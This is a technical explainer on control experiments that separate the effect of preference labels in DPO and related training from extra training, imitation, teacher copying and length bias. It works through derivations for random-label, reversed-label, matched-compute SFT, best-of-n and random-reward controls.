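# Control experiments that show whether preference optimization, and not extra training, caused a gain

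## What a preference-training run changes besides the preferences

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. Models usually score higher after this stage, but the comparisons are not necessarily the cause. The same run also gives the model more training, new prompts, and new answers to copy, and any of these can raise a score by itself. A control experiment repeats the run with one of these factors removed or held equal, so that the difference between the two results measures what that factor contributed.

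### From pretraining to preference pairs

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on a very large body of text. A pretrained model does little else but continue text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to reproduce example answers. In the notation of *Value Drifts* (2025), SFT minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averaged over the examples, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$.

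Preference optimization normally comes after SFT. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes the two by their targets, which are a curated answer for SFT and a ranking of candidates for preference optimization. Both stages have grown. Lambert puts the SFT data of InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, at about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a short round of reinforcement learning. Many recent recipes repeat and interleave the stages, so "before preference training" can refer to several points in training. Here, "starting checkpoint" means the model just before the stage whose effect is being measured.

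In a preference pair adapted from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run, then rest. A labeller who prefers the second answer marks it "chosen" and the first "rejected". The chosen answer is warmer, but it is also twice as long (48 words to 24), and the label does not record why the labeller preferred it.

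Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned such pairs directly into a training loss, known as DPO. For a single pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big), \qquad \text{where } \Delta_c = \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. $\Delta_c$ is positive if training has raised the probability of the chosen answer, negative if it has lowered it and zero if the probability is unchanged. $\Delta_r$ is the same difference for the rejected answer. $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps its input to a value between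 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm turns a value near 1 into a small loss.

At the first step the two models are identical, so $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are both zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the warm answer by 4 and lowers that of the blunt one by 6. The input to $\sigma$ is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. It would fall just as far if the warm answer dropped by 5 and the blunt one by 15, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often go down, which distinguishes DPO from simple imitation of the chosen answer.

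The label affects the formula only by determining which answer gets the subscript $c$. Flipping it does not change the prompt, the text of either answer, the reference model or $\beta$.

An older method of preference training uses a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The reward model learns from the pairs to give each answer a score $r$. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(r(y_c) - r(y_r))$, so a lead of one point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a labeller would prefer that answer. Reinforcement learning then samples new answers from the model being trained, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures (in nats) how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues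 derived DPO from this objective, which is why $\beta$ appears in both.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the correct ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The rewards can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the final answer, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When all eight answers earn the same reward, every score is zero and the rewards drive no update. Gwak and Ritter (2026) show in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* that if a tie-breaking bonus of at most 0.05 is added to such a group, dividing by the standard deviation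 makes the scores nearly as large as full-sized reward differences would. A bonus that measures nothing can therefore cause updates that a run without it would not make.

### What else the run adds

Any preference-training run adds gradient steps, even if its labels are worthless. A DPO pass over the pairs takes roughly twice the compute of an SFT pass over the chosen answers alone, because each pair puts two answers through the model instead of one, and the reference model adds further compute. The prompts are often new too, and training on competition mathematics may make a model better at competition mathematics regardless of the labels.

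If a stronger model (a teacher) wrote the chosen answers, the run is also partly a way of copying the teacher. Lambert describes two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose chosen answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and whose rejected answers came from one with 0.6 billion, so "chosen" amounts to "written by the larger model". *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the gap in capability between the models that wrote the two answers from the gap in judged quality between the answers. On-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained, contains no teacher's prose to copy.

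On-policy data can still bring in outside knowledge through the labeller. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, trained a model to summarize hospital stays. The model wrote all the candidate summaries. A second model, the critic, picked the better and worse ones by checking each claim against the patient's records. The critic had been trained on clinicians' annotations, so some of what the clinicians knew could reach the summarizer through the labels. A simpler use of the same critic might have done the same. Labels can also transmit traits unrelated to medical accuracy, such as the preference for a particular animal in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026).

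Preference training also pulls the model towards a reference model, while ordinary SFT has no such term. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to its starting checkpoint, which may preserve abilities that it would lose in unrestrained fine-tuning. If the preference run then beats SFT, this term may have caused the gain. In their sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues accounted for distance from the reference model by comparing the reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence, over 22 training runs.

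Length and format change as well. The presentation example shows how easily length gets into the data, and the final scoring can reward it again, because the judge (the model that scores the finished outputs) often has the same preferences as the critic. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Liu and colleagues warn of the opposite bias. A critic that counts unsupported claims will favour short, vague summaries, since they contain fewer claims to get wrong, so they required the two summaries in a pair to differ by no more than six claims.

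### Labels without information

The remaining factor is the labels. To isolate their effect, the run must be compared with one whose labels carry no information but whose starting checkpoint, prompts, answers, loss, $\beta$ and number of steps are the same. The most literal way to do this is a random-label control, in which a coin flip determines which answer in each pair counts as chosen. The counterpart for reinforcement learning is a random-reward control.

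A literal coin-toss control keeps the original pairs and randomizes which answer is preferred, so it removes only the critic's verdict. Published controls often differ from this in ways that change what they test. Liu and colleagues drew two new candidates at random for each prompt, then randomly chose which one to prefer. Only 6.41% of the resulting pairs contained the same two summaries as the real ones, so their control also removes the critic's choice of which answers to compare. Gwak and Ritter built both their real and their random pairs from correct answers only, so the random run still benefited from a correctness check. They also warn that invented random rewards may be distributed differently from real ones, and suggest shuffling the real scores among the answers in a group.

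A comparison with random labels tests only whether the preference signal helps. Papers often merge this claim with two others. The first is that the training stage helps, which can be tested by comparing the trained model with the starting checkpoint alone. That result is useful to a developer, but it can hold even when the labels are noise. The second is that a new loss beats an older one. Testing this requires running both losses from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, with equal care in tuning. The new loss can be better even if most of the gain from both losses comes from something other than the labels.

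Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Less Data, Better Alignment* that research on preference optimization often varies the objective while holding the data fixed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that comparing objectives overlooks what kind of behaviour a method can introduce. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. Comparisons between losses are also easy to confound. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reports that a separate SFT phase improved even ORPO and ASFT, two losses designed to work without one. If one loss is applied to a pretrained model and another to an SFT model, the comparison partly measures the effect of SFT.

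The table pairs each rival explanation with the control that rules it out. Matched-compute supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same prompts and the same amount of computation as the preference run. Best-of-n samples n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) does SFT on sampled answers that passed a scorer or checker.

| Rival explanation | Control | What the control does |
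|---|---|---|
| More gradient steps | Random-label control | Runs the same training with a coin in place of the labels |
| New prompts | Matched-compute SFT | Gives SFT the same prompts and the same computation |
| Better answers to imitate | SFT on the chosen answers | Keeps the winners and drops the rejected answers |
| A stronger teacher | SFT on the same teacher's answers | Lets both runs copy the same source |
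| Information from a critic | Best-of-n or RFT with the same critic | Uses the critic to select answers, without preference training |
| The pull towards the reference model | Comparison at equal KL divergence, or SFT with the same penalty | Puts both runs under the same restraint |
| Longer or better-formatted outputs | Pairs matched for length and format, or scoring that corrects for them | Takes away the advantage of sheer length or layout |
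| In reinforcement learning, updates of any kind | Random-reward control | Keeps the sampling and the updates and makes the rewards meaningless |

Few of these controls remove only one factor. Liu and colleagues used three side by side: SFT on the chosen answers to account for learning what good outputs look like, random pairs as a "negative control for generic DPO optimization", and best-of-8 to see how much the critic could help without training the summarizer.

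### Two controls, two answers

In a hypothetical example, a starting checkpoint scores 50 on a benchmark and DPO raises the score to 60. SFT on the chosen answers from the same preference pairs, with the same amount of compute, reaches 56. The same DPO run with random labels reaches 51. DPO's gain is therefore 10 points over the starting checkpoint, 4 over SFT, and 9 over the random-label run.

These figures do not conflict. SFT on the chosen answers already uses the labels, because the labels determine which answers are chosen, but it leaves out the rejected answers and the DPO loss. Those two together add 4 points over SFT, which is the figure that matters to a developer who already has the pairs and is deciding whether to use DPO.

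The random-label run keeps the rejected answers and the DPO loss but assigns the labels by coin flip. This also removes most of the imitation of good answers, because training makes the better answer more likely in about half the pairs and less likely in the other half. The 9-point gap therefore includes whatever the model gained by moving towards good answers, which SFT could have supplied too. If a strong teacher wrote every chosen answer, the gap also includes the teacher's contribution. The gap does show that the direction of the labels mattered in this run, but not whether a cheaper method could have produced most of the same benefit.

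The scores don't establish that extra training contributed one point, imitation five, and the contrast with rejected answers four. Each run started separately from the same checkpoint, so these effects may not add up. A fifth run, SFT on one answer picked at random from each pair, would help show how much the labels contributed to the SFT gain. If it scored 55, almost all of that gain would have come from further training on decent answers, and the labels would have added only one point. If it scored 51, the labels would account for most of the gain, because they identified the answers worth copying.

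In practice, the gain over a control run is often smaller. Gwak and Ritter's starting checkpoint averaged 25.91% over four benchmarks. DPO on random pairs reached 27.78%, and DPO on their own pairs reached 29.03%. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.25-point difference between the two DPO runs is −0.90 to 3.47, which includes zero.

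## Theory: what each control should show

Gwak and Ritter's run on random pairs finished 1.87 points above its starting checkpoint. To judge whether that is surprising, we need to know what training on meaningless labels should do, and for DPO we can derive much of this from the loss. We can make similar predictions for reversed labels, SFT on the chosen answers, best-of-n sampling and random rewards. All of these predictions assume idealized conditions, such as labels set by fresh coin flips or a model flexible enough to fit any distribution. When a result differs from its prediction, the first thing to check is whether the experiment met those conditions.

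### Random labels in DPO

Take one prompt with two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, numbered without regard to the label. Let $g = \beta(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)$ be the gap between the two changes in log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by $\beta$. Let $s$ be +1 if the label marks $y_1$ as chosen and −1 if it marks $y_2$. The DPO loss for the pair is then $-\log\sigma(s\,g)$, and its slope is

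$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dg} = \underbrace{\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}}_{\text{pull to the reference}} \;-\; \underbrace{\tfrac{s}{2}}_{\text{label}}$$

Training moves $g$ against this slope. The label term pushes $g$ up or down with the same force regardless of what the model has already learned. The pull does not contain the label. It pushes $g$ back towards zero, which is the value of $g$ for the reference model, and is zero when $g$ is zero.

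If a fair coin decides each label, $s$ averages to zero and only the pull is left. The expected loss is smallest at $g = 0$, where every run starts, so the expected gradient there is zero. A gap of 1 in either direction raises the expected loss from 0.69 to 0.81. If something later moves $g$ away from zero, the expected gradient step moves it back toward zero.

The pull exists because DPO weights each pair by how badly the model currently fits its label. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived, this weight is $\sigma(-s\,g)$, which shrinks as the fit improves. A constant weight would remove the pull but keep the label term. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted version and found it could make the model degenerate.

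Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing the pull. They had a model write 32 translations of each sentence, then built an extra "tied" pair from the two with the closest quality scores. The slightly better translation still counted as chosen, but the label on such a pair is almost random. Adding the tied pairs to the clear ones left the trained model closer to the reference, as measured by KL divergence, and made its translations worse. The restraint was stronger in translation, where ties made up half the pairs, than in summarization, where they made up about 15%.

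### Partly random labels

Now suppose $y_1$ really is better and each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The average of $s$ is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, and the expected slope is zero when $\sigma(g) = 1 - \varepsilon$, which gives

$$g^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

| Flip rate | Best gap, times $\beta$ | Gap in log-probability at $\beta = 0.1$ | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
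|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 22.0 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.39 | 13.9 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 25 times |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

With no flips, the loss has no finite optimum. It keeps falling as the gap grows, and the pull can never balance the label term.

The last column comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), which corrects the DPO loss for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$. It estimates that the corrected version needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO on clean labels. The correction divides by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so it is undefined at a flip rate of 50%, where *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says "no learning is possible".

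Under these formulas, the best gap at a 40% flip rate is small but still has the correct sign, so a run with 40% of its labels flipped is a poor stand-in for a random-label control. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs with labels flipped at that rate. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO had a mean reward of 0.88, against 0.99 for both the corrected loss and DPO on clean labels.

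Real labels also contain noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40%. Labellers can also disagree without anyone being wrong. *ROPO* proves that if a share $P$ of them would prefer $y_1$, flipping labels at a rate $\varepsilon$ below one half moves the best predicted preference from $P$ to $P + (1-2P)\varepsilon$. With 80% agreement and 40% flips, the best prediction is 56%, and $g^*$ is only 0.24. The difference between a real run and its coin-flip control thus measures the value of the labels with their errors included.

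### How a coin-flip run can still gain

The zero expected gradient is an average over all possible coin flips. An actual run uses one set of flips, which experimenters usually draw before training and reuse in every epoch. For any single pair, $s$ is then a constant, and the loss keeps falling toward zero as $g$ grows in the labelled direction. A model with enough capacity to treat each pair separately can memorize the labels and bring its training loss far below 0.69. Testing on held-out pairs exposes this memorization. If such a model assigns unseen pairs gaps of +2 or −2 that are unrelated to their labels, its loss on them averages 1.13 and it picks the labelled winner half the time. Drawing new labels for every epoch stops the model from repeatedly fitting the same noise.

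Label noise moves the weights even without memorization. At the starting checkpoint, the label term pushes each gap with a force of one half, in a direction set by a coin flip. If every pair pushed the weights along the same line, 10,000 correct labels would add up to 10,000 pushes, while 10,000 coin flips would add up to a net of about 100. Adam, the usual optimizer, narrows that difference because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. At its common momentum setting of 0.9, pure noise produces steps about a quarter as large as those from a perfectly steady gradient.

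Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, analyse soft labels, which split the credit between the two answers. They show that an even split removes the variance that the label adds to the gradient, which makes it a bad substitute for a coin-flip label. At the starting checkpoint, an evenly split label gives a gradient of exactly zero on every pair, so the model would never change and the run could not show the effect of extra training steps.

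Random pushes that average to zero can still change the average score. Suppose a toy model gives the right one of two answers 20% of the time, and a random step moves its log-odds up or down by 1 with equal probability. Its accuracy becomes either 40.5% or 8.4%, which averages 24.4%. Starting from 80%, the same step lowers the average to 75.6%. Real benchmarks are more complicated, but a small average gain from noise on hard questions would not contradict the derivation.

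Picking the best run can make the remaining random variation look like a gain. If random-label runs differ from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will average 1.16 points above their true mean. Picking the best checkpoint can have the same effect. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment with 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO had a mean reward of 0.93 at step 200, 0.72 at step 400 and 0.88 from step 600 on, so reporting the best checkpoint instead of the last would raise the result from 0.88 to 0.93. A fair control needs as many seeds and checkpoints as the real run, and the same rule for choosing among them.

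A gain like Gwak and Ritter's 1.87 points could come from memorized labels or noise. Repeating the control with several new sets of coin flips would show how much of such a gain depends on the particular flips.

### Reversed labels

Reversing every label changes the sign of $s$ in every pair. At the starting checkpoint the pull is zero, so the first gradient of the reversed run is the exact negative of the correct run's. The weights of the two runs then diverge, but flipping a label still changes the slope by exactly 1 at any value of $g$. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the corresponding property of the full gradient to build defences against tampered labels. If the model is log-linear, flipping a label shifts the full gradient by an amount that does not depend on the current weights. For a language model, this condition amounts to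 training only the last layer.

This suggests a simple split. If training changes the score only a little, the change is roughly the sum of an effect $F$ that does not depend on the labels and an effect $L$ that changes sign with them. The correct run then ends at $S_0 + F + L$ and the reversed run at $S_0 + F - L$, where $S_0$ is the score of the starting checkpoint. Solving for the two effects gives

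$$L = \frac{S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{reversed}}}{2}, \qquad F = \frac{S_{\text{correct}} + S_{\text{reversed}}}{2} - S_0$$

In the earlier hypothetical example, the starting checkpoint scored 50, DPO 60 and the random-label run 51. If a reversed run scores 42, the label effect is 9 points and the label-free effect is 1 point. If the two effects simply add, the random-label run should score $S_0 + F = 51$, which matches its actual score. If the reversed run had scored 30, the label effect would be 15 and the label-free effect −5, so the random-label run should have scored 45. The mismatch with 51 would show that the two effects don't simply add.

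For plain DPO, the label-free effect starts at zero because the first gradient depends entirely on which answer is labeled as preferred. A large $F$ must therefore come from something else. One possible source is an SFT term, which some recipes add to the loss, so that the average of the correct and reversed runs includes some imitation of both answers. Another possible source is that both answers in a pair tend to lose probability, as Lambert describes, which moves probability to answers outside the data whether the labels are correct or reversed.

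Additivity fails most clearly near a ceiling. Suppose the starting checkpoint answers 90% of questions correctly, the correct run reaches 94% and the reversed run falls to 60%. The formulas give a label effect of 17 points and a label-free effect of −13, although the correct run gained only 4 points, because the score can rise by at most 10 points but fall by up to 90. Long runs cause a similar problem, because large changes in the weights no longer change the score proportionally. Reversed training can also damage fluency, and half of the resulting drop in score would count as a benefit of the correct labels.

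When more than 50% of the labels are flipped, the best gap changes sign, and some methods use this. The loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) can train a pair in the opposite direction if the pair's estimated chance of being mislabelled is above 50%. A fully reversed dataset contains as much information as the original, so a model that does badly after training on it has still learned from the labels.

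### SFT on the chosen answers

If a team trains one model with DPO and another with SFT on the same chosen answers, how different should the results be? Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that minimizes the DPO loss for any preference data, without assuming that labellers follow a particular model of choice. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from these, the optimum is

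$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues prove this by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, but the flip-rate formula gives the same result. When the data compare $y_1$ with $y_2$, the first wins with a frequency proportional to $\pi_w(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)$ and the second with a frequency proportional to $\pi_w(y_2)\,\pi_l(y_1)$. The best gap is the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies. Dividing it by $\beta$ and separating the terms for each answer shows that training should change the log-probability of $y$ by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Random labels make $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ equal, so the optimum is the reference model, while reversed labels invert the ratio.

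If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, then $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The two cancel and leave $\pi_w$, the distribution of the chosen answers, which is also the target of SFT on those answers. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, both methods would therefore learn the same distribution, and the rejected answers would add nothing.

In practice $\beta$ is usually nearer 0.1, and then the targets differ widely. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, and they appear among the chosen answers in a ratio of 60 to 40. The SFT target is then 60%. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the ratio, 1.5, to the tenth power, which gives about 58, so its target is 98%. DPO can therefore beat SFT on the chosen answers just by moving the model further in the same direction. Filtering the SFT data more strictly might produce some of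 the same gain.

The independence assumption is doubtful for the most common kind of on-policy data. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and a labeller who always prefers A compares two samples at a time. If pairs with two identical answers stay in the data, A makes up three quarters of the chosen answers and one quarter of the rejected ones. The theorem then gives an optimal gap of $\log 9$, or 2.20, as if 10% of the labels were wrong. But the labeller chooses A in every pair that contains both answers, so no finite gap is optimal. The theorem fits better when the chosen answers come from one source and the rejected ones from another.

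Pan and colleagues also show that a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more often in the data than the current model predicts. At the start of training, the model predicts a 50% win rate for every answer, so the probability of an answer with random 50/50 labels doesn't change on average. The probability of an answer that never appears in any pair doesn't change either. That last result assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. In a real network the answers share weights, so training on some prompts changes the answers to others and can improve scores on a benchmark that the pairs don't cover.

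Another theorem of theirs concerns an online version of DPO. It assumes that

- the chosen answers come from a fixed source, such as human writers or a stronger model;
- the rejected answers come from the current model at every step, independently of the chosen ones;
- $\beta$ is small, and the gap $g$ stays small enough to replace $\sigma(z)$ with $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{4}$.

Under these conditions the DPO gradient is approximately

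$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

which is SFT on the chosen answers with a weak pull to the reference. The rejected answers drop out because of an identity that also governs random rewards. When a model samples its own answers, the gradient of their log-probability averages to zero:

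$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If a model gives answer A 80% of the time and B otherwise, and a single weight raises the log-odds of A, then training on A moves the weight by +0.2 and training on B moves it by −0.8. The model produces A four times as often, so training on its own samples leaves the weight unchanged on average. Training to make those samples less likely also has no average effect.

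The approximation for $\sigma$ is good early in training. At $z = 1$, which corresponds to a log-probability gap of 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1, it gives 0.75 against a true value of 0.73. At $z = 3$ it gives 1.25 against 0.95, so the theorem is of little use for runs that go that far. In Pan and colleagues' test, online DPO and continued SFT gave nearly equal results. Ordinary DPO meets the theorem's conditions less well, because it reuses rejected answers from before training. As the model moves away from those answers, their gradients stop cancelling. If DPO clearly beats matched SFT, the cause must therefore be something the theorem leaves out, and stale rejected answers are one possible cause.

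### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

Best-of-n does not change the model's weights, so its win rate against a single sample can be calculated from probability alone. Best-of-n draws $n$ answers, and the opponent is one more sample from the same model. If the scorer never gives ties, each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to have the top score. Best-of-n wins unless the opponent has the top score, so its win rate is $n/(n+1)$.

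The distance from the starting model follows from the same picture. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given one. For an ordinary sample $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Many papers have used this formula as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is only an upper bound, and that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound on the win rate. The derivation treats $u$ as continuous, but a language model has a finite number of possible answers and may produce the same one twice. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As $n$ grows, best-of-n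 approaches always returning the better answer, so its KL divergence levels off at $\log 2$ and its win rate at 75%, counting ties as half a win.

| n | Win rate, upper bound | KL, upper bound (nats) | Win rate, two-answer model | KL, two-answer model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 71.9% | 0.46 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 74.8% | 0.67 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 75.0% | 0.69 |
| 128 | 99.2% | 3.86 | 75.0% | 0.69 |

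The correction hardly matters for long answers. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the KL formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is 0.03 nats for $n = 128$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The correction does matter for short answers, such as those to the prompt "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at an $n$ of about 20.

The formula overestimates how far best-of-n moves from the starting model. Researchers often compare methods by plotting win rate against KL divergence, so a preference-trained model that only ties with best-of-n on such a plot may actually be behind.

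The win rates in the table hold only if the scorer that picked the answers also judges the comparison. Best-of-8 will beat a single sample about 89% of the time according to that scorer, even if it ranks answers by their number of commas. If the judge's preferences are unrelated to the scorer's, the win rate is 50%. A high win rate for best-of-n, or for a model trained on the scorer's preferences, is evidence of quality only if a different judge confirms it.

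Beirami and colleagues also analyse a procedure that draws answers until one passes a threshold. RFT trains the model towards this procedure's output distribution by doing SFT on all the answers that pass. If a share $w$ of the model's answers pass, the KL divergence is $\log(1/w)$ and the win rate is $1 - w/2$. A filter that passes one answer in four therefore gives a KL divergence of 1.39 nats and a win rate of 87.5%. Best-of-8 does slightly better, with at most 1.20 nats and close to 88.9% for long answers. Keeping the best answer also gave a better trade-off in their numerical examples than keeping whatever passed. A control run therefore has to match the selection rule as well as the scorer.

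A filter that passes answers at random leaves their distribution unchanged, so SFT on the answers it passes is SFT on the model's own samples. By the identity above, the expected gradient at the starting checkpoint is zero. Any systematic gain from RFT on a model's own answers must therefore come from what the filter selects or from the choice of prompts. RFT trains more on prompts that yield more passing answers, unless the developer equalizes the number of answers per prompt.

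### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

The policy gradient, which reinforcement learning follows to raise the expected reward, is the average of $A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over sampled answers. $A$ is the answer's score after subtracting a baseline, such as the group average in GRPO. If a coin decides the rewards, $A$ is independent of the answer, and the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

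$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\cdot 0 = 0$$

The result is still zero if the coin is biased, for example if it gives a reward of 1 with probability 90%, because the second factor is zero whatever the first one is.

In GRPO the first factor is also zero, because the scores within a group always sum to zero. This helps when an implementation divides each answer's log-probability by its length, since the gradient then no longer averages to zero on its own. Dividing the scores by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the result, because the standard deviation also depends only on the coin flips. A KL penalty adds a gradient toward the reference model, but as in DPO, this gradient is zero at the starting checkpoint.

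With random rewards, as with random labels, the update is zero only on average. If five answers in a group of eight happen to earn the reward, the update makes those five more likely and the other three less likely, and over many steps these random changes move the weights away from their starting values. The reward must also be independent of the answer. A run that gives random rewards for content but adds a bonus for putting the final answer in a box still has an informative reward for format.

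The derivation also assumes that nothing clips the update. Many implementations take several steps on the same batch of answers and cap the influence of any answer whose probability has changed too much since the model produced it. Whether this cap applies also depends on the sign of $A$, so the average no longer splits into two factors and random rewards can have a systematic effect. Researchers dispute how much of the published gains clipping explains.

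## Experiments that give supervised training the same data and compute

Matched-compute SFT tests whether a developer with preference pairs could do as well with SFT on the chosen answers as with preference optimization. But researchers match different quantities, and for some published SFT baselines they match very little.

### What "matched" can mean

Suppose a team has 10,000 preference pairs, and each answer is 300 tokens long. Each training step uses 100 pairs for DPO or 100 chosen answers for SFT. In the table, $N$ is the number of model parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens in an answer.

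| Run | Distinct answers | Answer tokens through the trained model | Optimizer steps | Compute per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1 epoch | 20,000 | 6 million | 100 | $16NT$ |
| SFT, 1 epoch | 10,000 | 3 million | 100 | $6NT$ |
| SFT, 2 epochs | 10,000 | 6 million | 200 | $12NT$ |
| SFT, 2.67 epochs | 10,000 | 8 million | 267 | $16NT$ |

SFT matches DPO's steps after one epoch, its tokens after two and its compute after about 2.7, so no single row matches all three. Raising the SFT batch to 267 answers would bring the 2.7-epoch run back to 100 steps, but the model would still see each chosen answer 2.7 times, compared with once in DPO. Adding the rejected answers to the SFT data would match the number of distinct answers but discard the preference labels. A control that keeps the DPO loss, such as the random-label run, matches DPO in every column.

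Tuning effort is harder to put in a table. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried seven values of $\beta$ at one learning rate, then four other learning rates for each of the two best values. That makes 15 DPO runs per model, which used as much compute as 40 epochs of SFT on the same pairs. Comparing the best run from such a search with one SFT run at default settings doesn't control for tuning, even if the two runs get the same amount of training.

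Which quantity to match depends on the question. Matching compute suits a developer with a fixed budget, while matching the number of training steps is more useful to a researcher who suspects that any further updates would have raised the score.

### How much SFT a DPO epoch buys

Running one token forward through a language model takes about $2N$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the intermediate values. SFT therefore costs about $6NT$ per chosen answer. DPO runs both answers forward and backward through the trained model, and forward only through the reference model:

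$$\underbrace{2 \times 6NT}_{\text{trained model}} + \underbrace{2 \times 2NT}_{\text{reference model}} = 16NT$$

One DPO epoch therefore uses as much compute as $16/6$, or about 2.7, epochs of SFT. The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities can be stored in the first epoch and reused in later ones. Two epochs of DPO then take $28NT$ instead of $32NT$. These estimates leave out the attention computation that grows with the square of the sequence length.

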